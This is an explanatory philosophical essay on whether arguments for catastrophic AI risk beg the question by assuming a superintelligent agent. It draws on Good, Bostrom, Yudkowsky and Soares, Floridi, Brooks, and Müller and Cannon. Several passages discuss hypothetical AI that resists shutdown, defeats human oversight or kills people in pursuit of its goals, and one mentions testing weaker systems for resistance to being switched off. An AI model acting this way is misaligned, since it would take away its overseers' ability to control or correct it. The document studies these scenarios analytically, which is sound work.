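# Can an argument for catastrophic AI risk be sound if it assumes a superintelligent agent?

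## What is an argument from an assumed superintelligence?

An argument from an assumed superintelligence starts from the premise that a machine far more capable than any human exists, then draws conclusions about what it would do and what would happen to people. Many of the best-known arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe take this form. A stark recent example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. They argue that if any company or group makes an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with an understanding of AI close to today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

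The thesis is a conditional, a sentence of the form "if A, then C". Asserting a conditional does not mean asserting that A or C will happen, and Yudkowsky and Soares add a few lines later that machine superintelligence does not exist yet and that people can still prevent it. Their condition is also narrower than the one in the book's title, because it excludes a superintelligence built by quite different methods or after a long advance in understanding.

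Critics object that arguments from an assumed superintelligence take for granted what most needs proof. Defenders reply that people can often know what an event would lead to without knowing whether it will occur. Both points have merit, and how much each one matters depends on which conclusion the argument is meant to support.

### The assumed machine, from Good to Bostrom

The form goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good wrote "Let an ultraintelligent machine be defined as" one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Mathematicians open proofs in the same way ("let n be an even number"). The phrase sets the subject of the discussion, and nobody takes it as evidence that the thing exists. A stipulated agent is a machine whose existence and properties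 an argument assumes from the start in this way.

Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design machines better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

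Much of the later writing on catastrophe is about that proviso. Good's own paper, however, opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Assuming the same agent can therefore lead to the conclusion that we should build it quickly or that we should fear it, depending on the steps that follow the definition.

Most writers now use the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As quoted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), a superintelligence is an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom called the definition tentative. Its breadth matters because, as the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) notes, computers have long outperformed people in narrow fields such as arithmetic and chess.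 According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they similarly mean a system that is better than every human at almost every mental task and "smarter than humanity collectively".

Bostrom's central claim is also conditional, but more guarded. According to the publisher's description of *Superintelligence*, if machine brains come to surpass human brains in general intelligence, the new superintelligence could become very powerful, and our fate would then depend on its actions as the fate of gorillas now depends on ours. The word "could" allows for a good outcome, which Yudkowsky and Soares rule out, at least for machines made with current methods.

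### Valid and sound arguments

A few terms from logic make the dispute easier to follow. Take an argument about a cold house:

1. If the pipes freeze tonight, they will burst.
2. The pipes will freeze tonight.
3. So the pipes will burst.

Lines 1 and 2 are the premises and line 3 is the conclusion. In the conditional on line 1, "the pipes freeze tonight" is the antecedent and "they will burst" is the consequent. The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Validity depends only on form, so the argument would stay valid if we replaced freezing and bursting with any other two events. An argument is sound when it is valid and all its premises are true.

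If the night turns out mild, the argument is valid but not sound, because line 2 is false. Line 1 may still be true, and a householder who wrapped the pipes in October because of it made no mistake. But the householder cannot infer line 3 from line 1 without line 2. Logicians call this step detaching the consequent, and it always needs the antecedent as a further premise.

An argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true, so a reader can accept that the conclusion follows and still reject it by denying a premise. Sebastian Benthall separates the two questions in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), his critique of Bostrom. He rewrote Bostrom's case as numbered propositions so that readers could check whether the conclusion follows. One proposition is that a system working to improve its own intelligence gets better at the work as it grows more intelligent,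 so its intelligence rises faster and faster, provided that "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further improvements, is low enough. Another is that the machine's goals are likely to conflict with humanity's. Benthall then criticized four of the propositions.

### Two premises and two conclusions

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Put in terms of superintelligence, the standard argument is:

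- Existence premise: someone will build a superintelligent agent, or may well do so.
- Conditional premise: if someone builds such an agent, catastrophe follows, or is likely.

Cappelen and colleagues use "extremely powerful" to mean able to threaten humanity's survival, which a system could be without meeting Bostrom's definition. Their idea of destruction includes extinction, a collapse of the human population over thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. Yudkowsky and Soares have a narrower outcome in mind, in which everyone dies.

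An argument from an assumed superintelligence can have either of two conclusions. One is that if anyone builds a superintelligence, catastrophe follows. The other is that catastrophe is coming or, in a milder version, that it is likely.

One way to argue that catastrophe follows if anyone builds a superintelligent agent is to suppose that someone has built one and reason step by step to the catastrophe. Logicians call this a conditional proof. Its conclusion is an if-then statement, and the supposition is not a premise of the finished argument. Showing that nobody will ever build a superintelligence therefore does not show that any premise is false. To refute the argument, a critic has to find a fault in the steps from the supposition to the catastrophe, for instance in an assumption about the machine's goals or about people's ability to stop it.

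An argument for "catastrophe is coming" needs everything the conditional argument needs, plus the existence premise, because it no longer just supposes the agent for the sake of argument. If the existence premise is false, the argument is unsound. If nobody has supported that premise, the argument gives a doubter no reason to worry. Whether an argument that assumes a superintelligent agent can be sound therefore depends on which of the two conclusions it draws.

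In the milder conclusion, the probability of catastrophe by this route is the chance that the agent comes to exist, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given that it does. Cappelen and colleagues break down both factors by listing ways humanity might survive. The existence premise is false if there is a "technical plateau", where the science proves too hard, or a "cultural plateau", where humanity bans the research. The conditional premise is false if there is "alignment", where powerful systems arrive but their goals keep them from destroying humanity, or "oversight", where people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the overall probability is the product of the four chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier safeguards have failed.

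The paper then gives probability estimates for some imaginary forecasters. The table regroups these estimates by premise. Its middle columns show the probability that both plateaus fail and the probability that both alignment and oversight fail, each found by multiplying the two individual probabilities.

| Forecaster in Cappelen and colleagues | Extremely powerful AI arrives | Destruction, if it arrives | Destruction overall |
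|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

These numbers are illustrations rather than measurements, but they show that a single estimate of the risk is little guide to a person's reasons. The "alignment fan" is more confident than the "cultural plateau fan" that extremely powerful AI will arrive, yet puts the overall danger less than half as high, because the two disagree sharply about the conditional premise. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is overconfident, given the difficulties they find with every route to survival.

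Real commentators also differ over which premise they question. An economist at Econlib, commenting on a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one came along, would emerge gradually and in many places at once. But he doubted that one would come along. He was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible, and remarked that observation teaches more about the world than imagination does. Kraus mostly questions the other premise, asking how hard it is to give such a system safe goals and whether one with the wrong goals would defeat humanity. He also asks what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system, which affects both premises because public alarm in those years might lead to a ban or to better safeguards.

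Surveys can also separate the premises. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent questions to 549 people, including the most cited authors in AI, and 170 replied. Respondents estimated when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In a separate question, they were told to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and to estimate the consequences. On average, they gave an 18% chance of an existential catastrophe and a further 13% chance of an outcome that was bad on balance. Among the most cited authors, the figure for existential catastrophe was 8%. The combined 31% is therefore an estimate of the chance of a bad outcome if the machine exists. To get the overall chance of a bad outcome from such a machine, that figure has to be multiplied by the chance that the machine is built.

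Yudkowsky and Soares hold both premises, although their thesis states only one. Kraus quotes their forecast that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point" and lists their grounds: companies are trying to build it and stand to profit, AI systems may come to automate AI research, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds inferior to biological ones. They decline to name a date. In the book's online supplement, under *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said when the first would be ready. They also acknowledge how little anyone knows about the path to superintelligence, and begin their answer to *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* by admitting that this "isn't clear". Their forecast seems to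 conflict with their insistence that people can still prevent superintelligence, unless it describes what will happen if nobody intervenes, in which case the book is trying to make its own existence premise false.

### Who presses the objection, and who answers it

The objectors include philosophers of technology, roboticists such as Rodney Brooks, and some AI researchers. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi compares the worry to fear of monsters in a dark room and calls true AI "utterly implausible". Wilks complains that Bostrom calls AI dangerous without closely studying its methods. He contrasts Bostrom with Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA, an early conversation program, before warning the public about it in 1976. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, says researchers have still not examined the assumptions behind the superintelligence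 narrative in detail. Some people who worry about AI also object. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for spending whole chapters on what a superintelligence would want and very little space on how anyone would make one.

Other critics make different objections, and each needs its own reply. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose reasoning *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out premise by premise, considers the argument untestable. He also considers the imagined machine contradictory, because it can destroy the world and yet be derailed by a coding error or blind rule-following. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs an argument about priorities, which holds that AI endangers humanity only through human frailty, that there are already good reasons to work on human frailty, and that scenarios about superintelligence therefore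 deserve few resources of their own. Someone could accept that argument and still believe that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

The defence comes mostly from AI safety researchers, with some from academic philosophers. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then at MIRI, first suggest that humans may create human-level AI this century and that far more capable systems may soon follow. They then ask separately how likely this is and what the consequences would be. Cappelen and colleagues try to shift the burden of proof by arguing that a sceptic who finds stories of destruction speculative relies on some story of survival, which may be just as speculative.

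In a blog post, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines a speaker who lectures a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience, he argues, would demand to know why anyone expected a Tyrannosaurus. A safety researcher replied in the comments, agreeing that today's language models will not lead to superintelligence. But he asked readers to imagine that tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning the animal, that nearly everyone thought they would eventually succeed, and that some founders of the field feared it could end in human extinction. In that case, he wrote, people should certainly be giving talks about fences.

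## Does assuming the agent beg the question?

When Newport's imagined audience asks why anyone expects a Tyrannosaurus, it is asking the speaker to defend an assumption. Critics often call the failure to defend such an assumption "begging the question". In everyday English the phrase now usually means "raising the question", but in philosophy an argument begs the question (*petitio principii*) when it uses a premise that nobody who doubts the conclusion has independent reason to accept.

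One simpler definition of begging the question is too narrow to cover some bad arguments, and another is so broad that it covers every good one. Both errors matter for arguments about superintelligence.

### Repeating the conclusion and containing it

An argument begs the question most plainly when its conclusion is among its premises. The entry *Fallacies* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately. Someone argues that unlimited freedom of speech benefits the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone should be free to say whatever they like. The premise restates the conclusion, so anyone who doubts one will doubt the other.

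It is easy to beg the question without repeating the conclusion as a premise, as Sgaravatti showed in *Petitio Principii* (2013). Suppose someone tries to prove that a house is haunted from two premises: "either the house is haunted or it is raining" and "either the house is haunted or it is not raining". The conclusion follows, and neither premise repeats it. But whatever the weather, one of the premises is true only if the house is haunted, so the argument is no better than one that simply repeats its conclusion.

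A wider test, which called an argument circular whenever its premises could not all be true unless its conclusion were true, would condemn every valid argument, because that is what makes an argument valid. John Stuart Mill came close to accepting this result in *A System of Logic* (1843; chapter reproduced by The Logic Museum). His example was a syllogism, an argument with two premises of a standard form: all men are mortal, the Duke of Wellington is a man, so the Duke of Wellington is mortal. Mill argued that nobody can be sure that all men are mortal without already being sure that the Duke, who was then still alive, is mortal, so the general premise presupposes what it is meant to prove.

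Mill knew that this was awkward, because people plainly do learn new things by such reasoning. It puzzled him that a whole science like geometry could be "wrapt up" in a few definitions and axioms. He answered that the inference happens earlier. We have seen John, Thomas and many others die, and from those cases we infer that the Duke will die too. "All men are mortal" is a note of that inference, and when we apply it to the Duke we are only reading our notes.

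Edward Buckner, who introduces the chapter on the site, calls Mill's complaint "astonishingly bad". An examiner who has marked a pile of anonymous papers can be certain that every candidate passed and still not know that Susan was a candidate. The examiner can therefore be certain of the general statement without being certain that Susan passed.

Mill and Buckner disagree about what the general premise contributes, but on either view the argument about the Duke is good, because the evidence for its general premise comes from other people's deaths. A critic who objects that the premises of an argument about AI already contain the catastrophe has noticed only that the argument is valid. It is more useful to ask where the support for those premises comes from.

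### What a doubter could accept

Whether an argument begs the question can depend on how its premises are supported, as in an example from the philosopher John Biro that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. All members of a committee are old Etonians (former pupils of Eton College), and Fortesque is a member, so Fortesque is an old Etonian. If the only way to establish the first premise is to look up where each member went to school, including Fortesque, the premise cannot be known before the conclusion. But if a bylaw admits only old Etonians, it supports the premise without anyone having to check Fortesque's schooling, and the same argument is a good one.

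Frank Jackson wrote in 1984 that an argument begs the question if any sane person who doubted its conclusion would hold background beliefs "relative to which the evidence for the premises would be no evidence" (quoted in Sgaravatti). One example is the argument that God exists because the Bible says so and everything in the Bible is true. People who doubt that God exists usually have no reason to think the Bible infallible. Sgaravatti adds that the argument would not be circular for a person who had good independent evidence that everything in the Bible is true.

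Walter Sinnott-Armstrong looked instead at the arguer's actual reasons. According to *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola 2009), he holds that an argument begs the question if the arguer's belief in a premise depends on believing the conclusion, or on the reasons for believing the conclusion. Ritola illustrates this with a loan applicant who gives Mrs Smith as a reference. When the bank manager asks how she can know that Mrs Smith is trustworthy, the applicant vouches for Mrs Smith. The manager could easily make her own enquiries about Mrs Smith. But if she relies on the applicant's word for Mrs Smith and on Mrs Smith's word for the applicant, she has not learned whether either is trustworthy.

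Douglas Walton treated begging the question as a fault in a dialogue where one person tries to persuade another and asks them to grant certain premises. The speaker begs the question by asking the other person to grant the disputed conclusion instead of arguing for it. David Sanford made a related point in *Begging the Question*, that we usually understand the charge in terms of the beliefs of the person, or the sort of person, the argument is meant for.

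These philosophers disagree about unusual cases, such as whether an argument that nobody has thought of can beg the question. Ritola thinks it can, because some propositions cannot support others regardless of what anyone believes. Their points of agreement matter more for arguments about AI. They agree that a valid argument can beg the question, and that the same words can be useless to one audience and informative to another.

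### The Four Horsemen and Newton's iPhone

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), Floridi sharply attacks arguments that assume a superintelligence. "Singularitarians" is his name for people who expect a superintelligence and fear that it will dominate humanity. He agrees with them that if some kind of superintelligence appeared, "we would be in deep trouble", and not merely because anything follows from a contradiction. But he says it is equally true that we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared.

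Floridi expected the reply that a superintelligence, unlike the Horsemen, could really develop. He called this "a mere logical possibility", meaning that the idea involves no contradiction. Someone who already feels unwell has a reason to say "I could be sick tomorrow". It is also possible that a relative you never heard of has just died and left you $10 million, but that possibility alone gives you no reason to expect the money. Floridi put superintelligence in the same class as the inheritance because in 2015 he thought nobody had any idea how to begin engineering one. He also called the Singularitarian view "irrefutable", like all views based on faith.

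Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, developed this last point in MIT Technology Review in 2017. He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton could not explain how it worked, so he would not know what it could not do. He might expect it to run for ever, as a prism does, and wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks we are in Newton's position when we imagine distant technology. We do not know its limits, and once it seems like magic, "anything one says about it is no longer falsifiable", meaning that no observation could show the claim to be wrong. Brooks uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world. When he doubts that people should fear AGI, people tell him that he does not understand how powerful it will be, and he answers that this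 is "not an argument".

Newton could still have predicted that the phone would fall if he dropped it. Once he had seen that its owner could talk to anyone in the world immediately, he could also have worked out that a general with such phones would have a great advantage over one who relied on messengers on horseback. To draw that conclusion, he only needed to know what the phone could do, not how it worked. In the same way, someone can assume that a superintelligent agent has certain abilities and work out what would follow from them.

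Brooks himself makes a conditional claim about superintelligence later in the essay. If people build such intelligent machines, he writes, the world will have changed a great deal by then, and people will have had plenty of experience with the less intelligent machines that came first. He supports this claim with the way technologies usually develop, so he cannot consistently hold that evidence never bears on claims about such machines. His objection applies best to people who assume the machine has whatever power their argument needs.

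### Four complaints under one name

Neither Floridi nor Brooks shows that an argument for AI risk has its conclusion among its premises. Their objections combine other complaints that people often confuse with circularity, but each needs a different answer.

| Complaint | The alleged fault | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | The only reason to accept a premise is the conclusion | A reason that someone who doubts the conclusion could accept |
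| Unsupported | The arguer gives no good evidence for a premise | Evidence |
| Trivial | The claim is true but uninformative, often because of how the arguer defined a word | Serious grounds on which an informed person could deny the claim |
| Untestable | No observation could count against the claim | A description of an observation that would |

Two of these complaints, that a premise is trivial and that it is unsupported, conflict if a critic aims them at the same premise, because a claim that is true by definition needs no evidence. Floridi avoids the conflict because he treats the conditional premise as true but uninformative and the existence premise as unsupported.

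His comparison with the Four Horsemen makes the conditional premise look more trivial than it is. In the Book of Revelation, the Horsemen have power to kill with sword, hunger and disease, so anyone who supposes they have appeared has already supposed the disaster. But Bostrom defines superintelligence only in terms of cognitive performance. An argument from superintelligence to catastrophe needs further premises about the machine's goals and human defences, and informed people reject those premises.

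Floridi grants that a superintelligent machine would be catastrophic if it existed, but the AI researcher Yann LeCun would not. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs LeCun's reasoning from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. He expects people to have AI assistants that are at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that block its attacks much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. *Why They Disagree* also found that the podcast's guests disagreed about existential risk mainly because of their forecasts and their premises about what causes what. If the conditional premise were trivial, they would have little to disagree about once they assumed the machine existed. Floridi's comparison still has force against the assumption that such a machine will exist, since a true conditional may be of little use when its antecedent is very unlikely.

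The charge that the argument is untestable also has to be assessed premise by premise. If someone claims that a superintelligence will exist "at some point", no number of years without one can refute the claim, although the machine's arrival would confirm it. Floridi mocks believers for preferring dates that are close enough to cause worry but too distant for them to be around when the forecast fails. A forecaster can meet this complaint by naming a date, or by naming abilities that machines should acquire on the way. Brooks's own essay describes a limit specific enough for later events to show whether it would last. He wrote that the computers of 2017 that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had "no chance" of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. He was right about those systems, but today's chatbots answer such questions easily.

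The most direct test of the conditional premise would be to build the machine, but nobody could do that safely. If the premise is true, the test might leave nobody alive to record the result. Scientists face the same problem with the claim that a full-scale nuclear war would end civilization, so they study fires, smoke and crops separately. Researchers can likewise test parts of the argument about AI on weaker systems, for example by checking whether those systems resist being switched off. They then have to argue that the results would carry over to a much stronger machine.

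Brooks's complaint succeeds against claims of unlimited power. If the defender answers every safeguard a critic proposes by saying that a superintelligence would have foreseen it, no fact about any safeguard could count against the defender's claim. The defender can avoid this problem by saying what the machine could not do.

### How a proof can assume something without asserting it

To see what happens to the assumption in a conditional proof, suppose someone wants to prove that if a whole number is even, its square is even.

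1. Assume that *n* is even.
2. Then *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*.
3. So *n*² = 4*k*² = 2(2*k*²), which is even.
4. Therefore, if *n* is even, *n*² is even.

The mathematician assumes line 1 for the sake of argument and discharges the assumption at line 4, so the result no longer depends on it. Line 4 is true even of 7, which is odd, because it is only a claim about what would follow if the number were even. The mathematician therefore doesn't need to prove that *n* is even. In a proof by contradiction, the mathematician even assumes the claim they want to refute, then shows that it leads to an absurdity.

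Logicians write the rule as follows, where A is the assumption, C is what follows from it, and Γ (the Greek letter gamma) stands for all the other premises:

If Γ, A ⊢ C, then Γ ⊢ A → C.

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right can be derived from the premises on its left, and the arrow means "if … then". The rule moves A from the premises to the "if" part of the conclusion and leaves Γ among the premises.

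A simple argument about superintelligence might have two premises in Γ. One is that any superintelligent agent built with current methods would have goals that conflict with human survival. The other is that people could not stop a superintelligent agent with such goals. The arguer then reasons:

1. Assume that someone has built a superintelligent agent with current methods.
2. By the premise about goals, its goals conflict with human survival.
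3. By the premise about stopping it, people cannot prevent it from achieving those goals.
4. So humanity does not survive.
5. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligent agent with current methods, humanity does not survive.

At line 5 the arguer discharges the assumption that the agent exists. The conclusion still depends on the premises about goals and about stopping the machine, and it is no better supported than they are. A critic who suspects that the argument begs the question should therefore examine those two premises.

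In practice, few people would claim that either premise is certain, and longer arguments have more places to fail. One common objection is that AI could threaten human existence only if a long series of "ifs" all came true. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey that sides firmly with those who worry, rejects this objection on the grounds that AI already does harm and grows more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. That does not answer the objection, because present harms do not show that each further step is likely. If an argument needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A better reply would be that several routes lead to catastrophe, so the failure of one step might not prevent it.

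### Testing three versions of the argument

Jackson also distinguished two purposes of arguing, which *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects* calls "teasing out" and "convincing". Someone can assume a superintelligent agent to tease out what would follow. But to convince people who doubt that there will be a catastrophe, they need premises those people can accept.

An argument that concludes only that catastrophe follows if anyone builds a superintelligent agent does not beg the question by assuming the agent. Someone who is sure that nobody will ever build one can still accept that conclusion, as Floridi does. But the argument would be circular, like the loan applicant's reference, if the arguer's only reason for expecting hostile goals were the belief that superintelligence would be catastrophic.

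The critic's best rejoinder is that nobody knows enough about the machine to draw conclusions from its existence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compares proposals for specific AGI safeguards to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They answer that a lack of understanding is no reason to stop investigating. This is a fair defence of research, but it doesn't support the conditional premise, because we can't conclude that such a machine would be catastrophic without knowing what it would be like. A defender therefore needs evidence about the goals and powers it would have, and can try to provide it. The critic may add that audiences tend to forget the "if", which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls foreshortening the conditional, but that is a fault in how people use the conclusion.

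Suppose a speaker asserts without evidence that someone will build a superintelligent agent, and concludes that catastrophe is coming. On Sinnott-Armstrong's account, this argument is circular only if the speaker's belief in the agent depends on believing in the catastrophe. Expecting a catastrophe would be an odd reason to expect the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, point instead to companies' efforts and incentives, which someone undecided about catastrophe can investigate independently.

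In a looser sense, the speaker does beg the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but the dispute is about whether execution is murder, so the arguer is "smuggling in as settled a question that remains open". A speaker who announces without argument that superintelligence is coming begs the question against Floridi and the economist at Econlib in the same way. The announcement would not beg the question against an opponent who already expects superintelligence but thinks people will be able to control it.

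The argument is more exactly described as unsupported than as question-begging. It gives doubters like Floridi no reason to change their minds, but evidence for the existence premise could repair it without changing the rest. The critic's best reply is that defenders often offer a bare possibility instead of evidence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy object that sceptics who expect superintelligence only in the distant future ignore "a non-zero possibility" of an earlier arrival. Floridi could reply that there is also a non-zero possibility of the Four Horsemen arriving. He also complains that his opponents start from real problems, such as job losses, and jump to the fear that their next Honda Civic will have a mind of its own. The critic's reply is fair, so defenders need evidence about superintelligence in particular. Floridi needs up-to-date evidence too, because his confidence that no such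 machine is coming rested on the state of engineering in 2015.

Someone could define a superintelligence as a machine that can defeat any human resistance. It would then be true by definition that people could not stop it if it turned against them. A conditional proof that assumes such a machine and concludes that it would defeat human resistance establishes something close to "if *p*, then *p*". The arguer would still need a separate premise about the machine's goals, because an unbeatable machine could be kind.

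The definition is harmless as long as everyone remembers that it makes the agent unbeatable. Using it to conclude that governments could not shut down a dangerous AI system begs the question. It also makes the premise that such an agent will exist much harder to support, because evidence that machines are overtaking people in mathematics or programming does not show that anyone will build a machine that no human effort could defeat. Someone who uses "superintelligent" to mean "better than people at intellectual work" when predicting that the machine will arrive, and "unbeatable" when predicting what it will do, commits the fallacy of equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this fallacy with an argument that death must be happiness because each is "the end of life", a phrase that means life's finish in one premise and its purpose in the other.

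Defenders can point out that Bostrom's definition does not mention defeating anyone. The critic's best reply is that people can rely on the stronger definition without stating it, as Brooks's opponents seem to do when they tell him he does not understand how powerful AGI will be. In the podcast interviews that *Why They Disagree* analysed, speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones. The researchers suggest that speakers consider such premises too obvious to state.

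In the same interviews, Roman Yampolskiy compares keeping a superintelligence under control forever to building a "perpetual safety machine", and infers that it is impossible because perpetual motion machines are impossible. Someone who thinks that people could keep control has no reason to accept the comparison. But the researchers also found an unstated premise in his argument, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. A doubter can check that against the history of software without first deciding whether a superintelligence could be controlled.

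## What is built into the word "superintelligence", and can the argument do with less?

Yampolskiy was not unusual in leaving a premise unstated. People who argue about superintelligence often leave several inside the word itself. An argument that assumes a superintelligent agent usually assumes four things about it:

- Capability: it does intellectual work better than people do.
- Agency: it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of goals.
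- Conflicting goals: it could achieve its goals more fully if people were dead or powerless.
- Power: it can get its way in the world even when people resist.

These do not always occur together. A chess program has superhuman capability in one field but is not generally feared. A child who inherits a throne may command an army before learning to read. Bostrom's definition covers only capability. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes similar distinctions. It separates the questions of whether superhuman systems would pursue goals, whether those goals would be bad, and whether systems with bad goals could take control of the future from humans.

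### Passing every test and getting its way

Suppose a city council has voted to disconnect a machine. On one definition, the machine is superintelligent because it scores higher than any person on every exam anyone can devise, including those in law, medicine and negotiation. Nobody can tell from these scores whether the council will succeed. The machine may have no goal that disconnection would frustrate, or it may have such a goal but no way to stop an electrician from disconnecting it.

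On another definition, a machine is superintelligent if it reliably brings about whatever it aims at. If such a machine aims to stay on, the definition alone implies that the council will fail to switch it off, just as the definition of a superintelligence as unbeatable does.

Few people adopt the second definition outright, but some common ones come close to it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who drew on more than 70 earlier definitions and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls giving a similar definition to someone who then asked whether it made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel decided that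 he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

Legg and Hutter's version can avoid this objection because of the words "wide range". Stalin got his way as the head of a police state, but he might have achieved very little as a junior clerk or a shipwrecked sailor. A definition that covers many starting positions measures skill more than rank. For the same reason, we can't use it to infer how much a machine would achieve from the one position it would actually start in, on a company's servers, among staff who can disconnect it.

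Carlsmith (2021) defines intelligence more carefully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. When he calls a system more intelligent than humans, he means only that it is better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He excludes broader notions such as "achieving objectives". This leaves open whether a better planner would achieve its objectives.

### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

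Vincent Müller, who ran the expert survey with Bostrom, and his fellow philosopher Michael Cannon think that the word "intelligence" conceals a fault in the standard argument. Müller and Cannon reconstruct that argument in three lines:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

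They call line 1 the singularity claim. Line 2 is a short form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, named after axes at right angles on a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, an agent could in principle sit at almost any point, so a highly intelligent machine could have counting grains of sand or making paperclips as its only goal.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In line 1 it means general intelligence, the all-round ability that people have, raised to a much higher level. In line 2 it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. With the meanings written in, the argument becomes:

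1. AI with superhuman general intelligence is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Line 3 no longer follows, because line 2 does not cover the goals of the machine in line 1. The argument would then equivocate, like the argument that uses "the end of life" in two senses. The obvious fix is to use one meaning throughout, and Müller and Cannon try this with each of the two meanings.

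If both lines are about general intelligence, they think line 2 is false. People can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see this as a poor way to spend a life. A machine that far outperforms people in every area should be able to do the same.

If both lines are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt line 1. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays better than any person but isn't dangerous, because its calculations cover only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and notice that it needs electricity, or that its opponent would take a bribe. Müller and Cannon compare playing within the game to being a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order. Stepping outside it is more like being a general, who keeps having to work out what the problem is and may decide to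 lose a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon then imagine "AlphaGo+++", a hugely improved version of AlphaGo. Those who fear such a machine expect it to have thoughts like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and even to conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. But they do not expect it to conclude that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They argue that a machine able to think broadly enough to reach the first two thoughts could also reach the third.

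Müller and Cannon also consider two extra assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is that nobody can reason about goals at all, because any goal is as good as any other. They reply that the argument's defenders neither state nor justify this, and that it would make human extinction a "risk" only by some people's standards. The other is that a machine might see what is right but feel no motivation to do it. They accept that this may be possible, but say it would need its own defence, and that the argument would then no longer depend on the orthogonality thesis. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They grant that they could be wrong, and that capable instrumental AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

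### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He cannot think of any part of intelligence, including the ability to reason about ethics, that would not serve some goal. He argues that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals but would almost always decide to keep them.

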